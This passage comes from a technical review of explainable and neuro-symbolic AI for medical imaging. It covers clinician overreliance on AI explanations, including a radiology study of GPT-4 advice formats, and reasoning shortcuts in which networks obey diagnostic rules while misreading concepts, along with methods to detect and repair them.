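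Named findings might have worked better, because readers are more likely to notice that "low bone density" is a strange reason for diagnosing pneumonia when it is written out. But if the system's list contained only signs of lung disease, the system would name one of those instead, and readers would not see the irrelevant reason.

The wider evidence is also discouraging. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence found that explanations increased it. But only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. Ud Din and colleagues also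 describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without added numerical attributes.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a newer randomised experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

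| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists who followed correct advice | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis (P = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists recognise errors.

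The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. They did better with the reasoning because they followed correct advice more often and because the advice was correct more often. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. They did find a benefit across all cases, using a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness (P = 0.016). The reasoning may therefore help somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show that it protects radiologists from wrong advice any better than no explanation does.

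The list's poor result is surprising because doctors routinely work with lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. A familiar format can evidently increase overreliance, which is a concern for designers who expect clinical vocabulary to make an explanation safer.

The Heidelberg group has also turned to language models. Its latest study, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

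### Who benefits, and which designs help

It isn't clear whether experience protects doctors from being misled by explanations. In the 2024 dermatology study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used it lost the most accuracy. The 2025 study found no link with years of experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises another study, in which the least experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. These studies used different tasks and measured experience differently, so their findings may not conflict.

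The two designs that reduced overreliance in Ud Din and colleagues' review both made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heat map. The studies were small, with 10 and 16 clinicians. An ontology could support the first design well, because a reasoner could list the criteria that favour melanoma and those that favour a nevus, and the doctor could then weigh them.

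How easily doctors can check the advice may matter as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that AI helps most when it points to a specific finding that a clinician can verify by looking, and less when it offers a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. If so, an outlined patch of grey in a skin lesion is a good kind of explanation, provided dermatologists can agree on whether the grey is there.

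A trial could test this by showing correct diagnoses with false findings and wrong diagnoses with plausible ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar method for a different task, in which clinicians received randomly shuffled explanations in ten cases without being told. For a SWRL system, researchers could randomise doctors to see the diagnosis alone, with its findings, or with both its findings and the rule that fired. Each doctor would need to see many more wrong diagnoses than the three or so that each clinician saw in the 2024 study. With 12 each, the confidence interval for agreement with wrong advice would be about half as wide.

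## When a network obeys the rules but misreads the image

An explanation that names findings is useful only if each name matches what the network detects. A network can learn to satisfy the rules and predict the right labels while giving the concepts the wrong meaning, which is called a reasoning shortcut. This can happen when the concepts are unlabeled and the network has to learn them from the final labels. A reasoning shortcut differs from concept leakage, in which a concept's score also carries other information.

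### Digits learned from their sums

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, without labelling any digit. The networks saw pairs of images and the sum of each pair. In the basic version there were only four kinds of pair: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of reading the digits fit all four sums:

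| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With shortcut A, the network reads "2 + 3" as 3 + 2 and "2 + 4" as 3 + 3, so both sums are correct. Both shortcuts get every 0 and 1 right and every 2, 3 and 4 wrong, which gives about 41% accuracy on MNIST's test images of these five digits. NeurASP, which connects a network to a logic solver, averaged 41.1% over ten runs, and so did Takemura and Inoue's method. If one run had read the digits correctly, the average would have been about 47%, so apparently every run of both methods learned a shortcut.

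Some other methods scored lower. Shortcuts can't explain that, because any network that satisfies all four rules must read 0 and 1 correctly. Logic Tensor Networks, the method used for the hippocampus, scored 19.1%, which is what a network would get by labeling every image 0.

### A referral rule with two interchangeable findings

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops every time. The same thing could happen in retinal screening. In this constructed example, the rule is "refer if there is a haemorrhage or an exudate", and the network learns from referral decisions alone. It ends up with the two findings swapped:

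| Findings in the eye | Correct decision | Findings the network reports | Its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Don't refer | Neither | Don't refer |
| Haemorrhage only | Refer | Exudate only | Refer |
| Exudate only | Refer | Haemorrhage only | Refer |
| Both | Refer | Both | Refer |

Every referral is correct and every decision follows the rule. More training images would not help, since the table already covers every possible eye.

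The swap is one of 26 possible shortcuts here. The network can report each of the three combinations that need a referral as any of the three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, only one of which is correct. Another shortcut is to report a haemorrhage whenever the network detects any lesion.

Now suppose the clinic adds the rule "if there is an exudate, scan the eye for macular oedema". Of 1,000 invented patients, counting one eye per patient, 850 have neither finding, 80 have only haemorrhages, 20 have only exudates and 50 have both. The network with the swap still makes all 1,000 referral decisions correctly, but it orders unnecessary scans for the 80 patients with only haemorrhages and no scans for the 20 with only exudates. Checking the accuracy of its findings might not reveal the swap either. Its haemorrhage output is right for 90% of patients, because most have neither finding,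 yet it detects only 50 of the 130 patients who have haemorrhages.

Corrections can also do harm. If an eye has only a haemorrhage, the network recommends referral but gives an exudate as the reason. An ophthalmologist who finds no exudate and deletes that label, without adding the haemorrhage, cancels a referral that the patient needs. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) lists understanding, correction and debugging among the uses that are impaired when concepts have unclear meanings.

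Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if people need only accurate labels that obey the rules. Shortcuts would not harm a screening service that used the referral decisions and ignored the findings, but that service would also have no use for the explanations.

### Obeying a rule by never meeting its condition

A network can satisfy the rule "if there is a haemorrhage, the eye is not healthy" by never reporting a haemorrhage. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A logic loss can make it more likely (see the section on the hippocampus).

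Rule satisfaction can favour the worse network. Suppose one network never reports a haemorrhage in the 1,000 patients above, so its rule satisfaction is 100%. A second network finds haemorrhages in 120 of the 130 patients who have them but calls five of those 120 eyes healthy, so its rule satisfaction is 99.5%. Counting only the cases in which a network reports a haemorrhage reveals the problem, because the second network then scores 96% and the first has no score.

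Takemura and Inoue measured this effect with digits. They removed the label from every 6 in the training data and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network satisfies this rule for a given 6 if it either recognises the 6 or avoids calling the rotated image a 9:

| Method | Rotated 6 not read as 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without the rule | 33.0% | 0% |
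| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

With Semantic Loss, a logic loss based on the probability of satisfying a rule, the network obeyed the rule perfectly but did not recognise a single 6. DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars, was the most successful at teaching the network to recognise 6s. It also let the network read most rotated 6s as 9s, as a person would.

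### Symmetries in the rules

Shortcuts like the referral swap come from symmetry in the rule. The rule treats haemorrhages and exudates identically, so a network can swap them and still satisfy it. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, turn this idea into a test that designers can apply to the rules before training.

They treat learning as a puzzle in which each of the network's outputs must receive a concept name. A mapping $\phi$ from outputs to names is valid if it satisfies every rule. The rules are free of shortcuts if the intended mapping $\phi^*$ is the only valid one. The main result is a necessary condition for this, and it assumes that

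- there are as many outputs as names,
- the intended mapping gives each output a different name, and
- the intended mapping satisfies the rules.

Under these assumptions, if the rules are free of shortcuts, then exchanging any two names in the intended mapping must break at least one rule. Otherwise, the exchange would produce another valid mapping, which would be a shortcut. The referral rule fails this test because exchanging "haemorrhage" and "exudate" does not break it.

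Rules that pass this test can still let a network assign the wrong names. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs, each named 0, 1 or 2. Each output must be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping two names always breaks a rule, but shifting all three along by one does not, so (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid. A similar error could occur with vertebrae. If a network gives every vertebra the name of the one below, the names are still in the correct order, although swapping two of them would break it.

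Assuming that every output gets a different name can also hide shortcuts. Both digit shortcuts in the first table use one number twice, so an analysis limited to one-to-one mappings finds neither. Yet the networks apparently took one in every run, because an ordinary classifier can use the same name for two different digits. Takemura and colleagues therefore also report the count without this restriction.

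Checking that a network satisfies the rules can't reveal any of these shortcuts, because every valid mapping satisfies the rules by definition. Marconato and colleagues report that even an unlimited supply of correctly labelled images can't guarantee that a network learns the right concepts if two combinations of findings lead to the same label and the network is flexible enough to learn either. They also report that if no shortcuts exist, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. Two of the conditions for this result are demanding for medicine. The rules must be correct, and each image must show unambiguously which findings are present. A blurred photograph in which a dot could be a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage does not meet the second condition.

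### Checking and repairing a set of rules

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program took at most about half a second on each of eight benchmarks, but it stopped counting at 10,000 alternative mappings. Without the one-to-one restriction, all eight benchmarks had shortcuts, and the two driving benchmarks reached the counting limit. Some of these counts might fall with more data, because the team used only a few artificial examples for the driving and geometric tasks.

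The program can also repair the rules by fixing the meaning of one output at a time until only the intended mapping remains. The basic digit task needed one addition, while one of the driving tasks needed 21, one for each of its outputs. The repair failed on the other driving task. Someone also has to label images before a network can learn from these additions.

In theory, a few labels from an expert can be enough to identify the intended mapping. If $k$ shortcuts remain and there are $r$ names, it takes at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels, rounded up. In one of the paper's examples, with four names and seven shortcuts, two labels are enough. If a network either swaps haemorrhages and exudates or gets both right, a single labelled lesion would show which it does. Real networks are rarely this consistent, since one may confuse the findings in some eyes and not in others.

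### Labelling some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and penalise the network for getting them wrong. Labelling can take considerable expert time. The breast ultrasound study in an earlier section needed up to 28,000 judgements. Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case the labels must cover every combination of concepts (1,024 for ten yes-or-no findings), because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations and misread the rest. They suggest concentrating on concepts whose confusion would do harm, which in the referral example means labelling eyes with exactly one of the two findings.

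Prototypes reduce the number of labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, which places it at a point in an abstract space. The prototype of a concept is the average position of its labelled examples. For a new image at position $z$, the probability of concept $c$ with prototype $p_c$ is

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-p_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z-p_{c'}\rVert^2}}$$

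If a lesion's squared distance is 1 from the haemorrhage prototype and 3 from the exudate prototype, its probability of being a haemorrhage is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The network could swap the two findings only by placing haemorrhages closer to the labelled exudate than to the labelled haemorrhage, which they resemble.

With one labelled example per concept, the average F1 score for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on scenes of coloured geometric shapes. The method's theory assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster. This is plausible for digits, but retinal haemorrhages range from small dots to large blots, so a single example could hardly represent them all.

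Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues simplify the training in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026). Their program lists combinations of concepts that fit a label, such as the nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 that add up to 10, and gives more weight to those that resemble the labelled examples. Digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for a similar method without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, it was 99%, compared with 32%. Each pass through the training data took up to 50% less time than with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, and designers don't need to write a new logic loss for each task.

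### Adding rules that break the symmetry

A new rule can remove shortcuts if it treats the confused concepts differently. In the referral example, the clinic could train the network on correct decisions about oedema scans as well as referrals. A network that swapped the findings would then make mistakes during training. Three of the 26 shortcuts would remain, all involving eyes with exudates. The network could still report "exudate only" as "both", or the reverse, because those eyes need a referral and a scan either way. Removing these shortcuts would require another rule whose outcome depends on whether an eye with exudates also has haemorrhages. Each rule also needs its own labels. For the scan rule, these are the correct scan decisions for every training image.

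Some added constraints rule out fewer misreadings than others. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Telling it which digit in each pair is larger still allows a shortcut, in which it reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Supplying the products, 20 and 6, rules out that shortcut, but the network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, because neither sums nor products depend on the order. Supplying both the products and the comparison leaves only the correct reading. In diagnosis, though, designers can't always add a rule that would help a network distinguish two lesions, because the rule must also be true.

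Removing every shortcut on paper doesn't ensure that training finds the right solution. Takemura and Inoue added further sums to their four original ones and measured how many digits the networks read correctly:

| Sums in training | NeurASP, every pair written out | NeurASP, short form | Takemura and Inoue's method | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1% | 41.0% | 41.1% | 19.1% |
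| With 0 + 2 = 2 | 97.4% | 41.1% | 68.3% | 19.1% |
| Also with 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 19.1% |

The single sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, because it fixes the 2, and the sums 5 and 6 then fix the 3 and the 4. Yet only one version of NeurASP benefited fully. The other, which uses the same arithmetic in a more compact form, did not improve until Takemura and Inoue added more sums. The same knowledge can therefore produce very different networks depending on how it is written.

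### Differentiable logic programming

Takemura and Inoue's own method needs no concept labels. It represents the rules as a matrix with one row per rule and a column for each elementary statement, such as "this image shows a 6", and for its negation. The network supplies a degree of truth $w_i$ for each statement. A condition with $n$ parts has the truth value

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - (n-1)\right)$$

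When the network breaks a rule, an additional statement, "there is a violation", becomes true to some degree, and training pushes this degree towards zero. Every statement has its own column, so the training signal directly reaches the output responsible for it.

Takemura and Inoue argue that this forces the network to give a definite reading, so that it can satisfy the rule about the 6 only by recognising the digit. The results only partly support this. Their network recognised 92.3% of the 6s, but it also avoided reading the rotated image as a 9 in 77.7% of cases. For a rule with condition $a$ and conclusion $b$, the violation is $\max(0, a-b)$. This is equivalent to the formula $\min(1-a+b,\ 1)$ from the hippocampus section, so training can still reduce the violation by lowering $a$.

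The benefit also varied with the digit and the dataset. When the missing digit was 9 instead of 6, the method recognised 65.6% of the 9s, while DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. On USPS, another digit collection, the method recognised 42.4% of the 6s and 19.4% of the 9s. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that they tested it only on digits.

### Making the uncertainty visible

Even if nobody can remove a shortcut, a system can show which concepts are unreliable. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains several networks on the same labels and encourages them to find different solutions. Five to ten networks are usually enough. In the referral example, one network might learn the findings correctly and another might swap them. For an eye with only a haemorrhage, averaging their predictions would give a 50% chance of "haemorrhage only" and a 50% chance of "exudate only".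 The referral would still be certain, but an ophthalmologist would know to check the reason for it.

The system has to track combinations of findings for this to work. If it stores only a 50% probability for each finding and treats the two as independent, it calculates a 25% chance that the eye has neither. The probability of referral then drops from 100% to 75%, although both networks recommend referral. Many neuro-symbolic systems assume this kind of independence because it speeds up the calculation.

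Training several networks takes more computation, but the main weakness is that they may all learn the same shortcut, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Their disagreement is more useful, because experts can use it to choose which concepts to label next. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues summarise, choosing labels this way improved concepts more than the standard method of requesting labels where a single network was unsure. A newer system, NeSyDM, gets comparable or better uncertainty estimates from one network, which fills in the concepts step by step.

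### What is known about medical images

The experiments in this section all used toy tasks, except for some on photographs of road scenes, which are the closest to medical images. The results on road scenes are less encouraging. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on them, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented every shortcut. Their comparison includes no medical task, and the referral example shows that a shortcut can occur in medicine, but not how often.

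Testing this on medical images would be fairly simple. Researchers could take retinal photographs in which experts have outlined the lesions, hide the outlines, and train a network on referral decisions and the rule. They could then compare the network's findings with the outlines, repeat the training with different random starting weights, and count how often each shortcut appears.

Most of the systems in earlier sections are at lower risk than the network in the referral example because experts labelled their concepts. A segmentation network trained on outlined haemorrhages and exudates gets every outlined lesion wrong if it swaps the two, so ordinary training discourages the swap. If its developers freeze the network before applying the rules, the rules can't alter what its outputs mean. The protection weakens if they instead keep training the network on referral decisions alone, because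 nothing then penalises it for confusing the two findings.

Systems that learn their rules as well as their concepts can go wrong in more ways. For example, a network could learn an output that is high when a haemorrhage is absent, and a learned rule could compensate by reversing it. Marconato and colleagues report that such joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Labelling the concepts helps, but does not guarantee that the system learns the right rules.

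A network trained on labelled lesions also learns only what lesions look like in the training images. A new camera may change their colour or sharpness, and another population may have combinations of findings that were rare in training. The effect is hard to predict, since the heart segmentation of Chaban and colleagues lost little accuracy on other manufacturers' scanners, but the Heidelberg skin system did much worse at a new clinic. If a detector mistakes haemorrhages for exudates in images from a new camera, the referral rule still holds for every patient and the referrals may still be correct.

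A hospital can check for this by having an expert label the findings in a small sample of its own images. If a network misreads 10% of eyes, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error. For the referral rule, the sample should include only eyes with exactly one of the two findings, according to the expert, because a network that swaps the findings still describes eyes with both or neither correctly.
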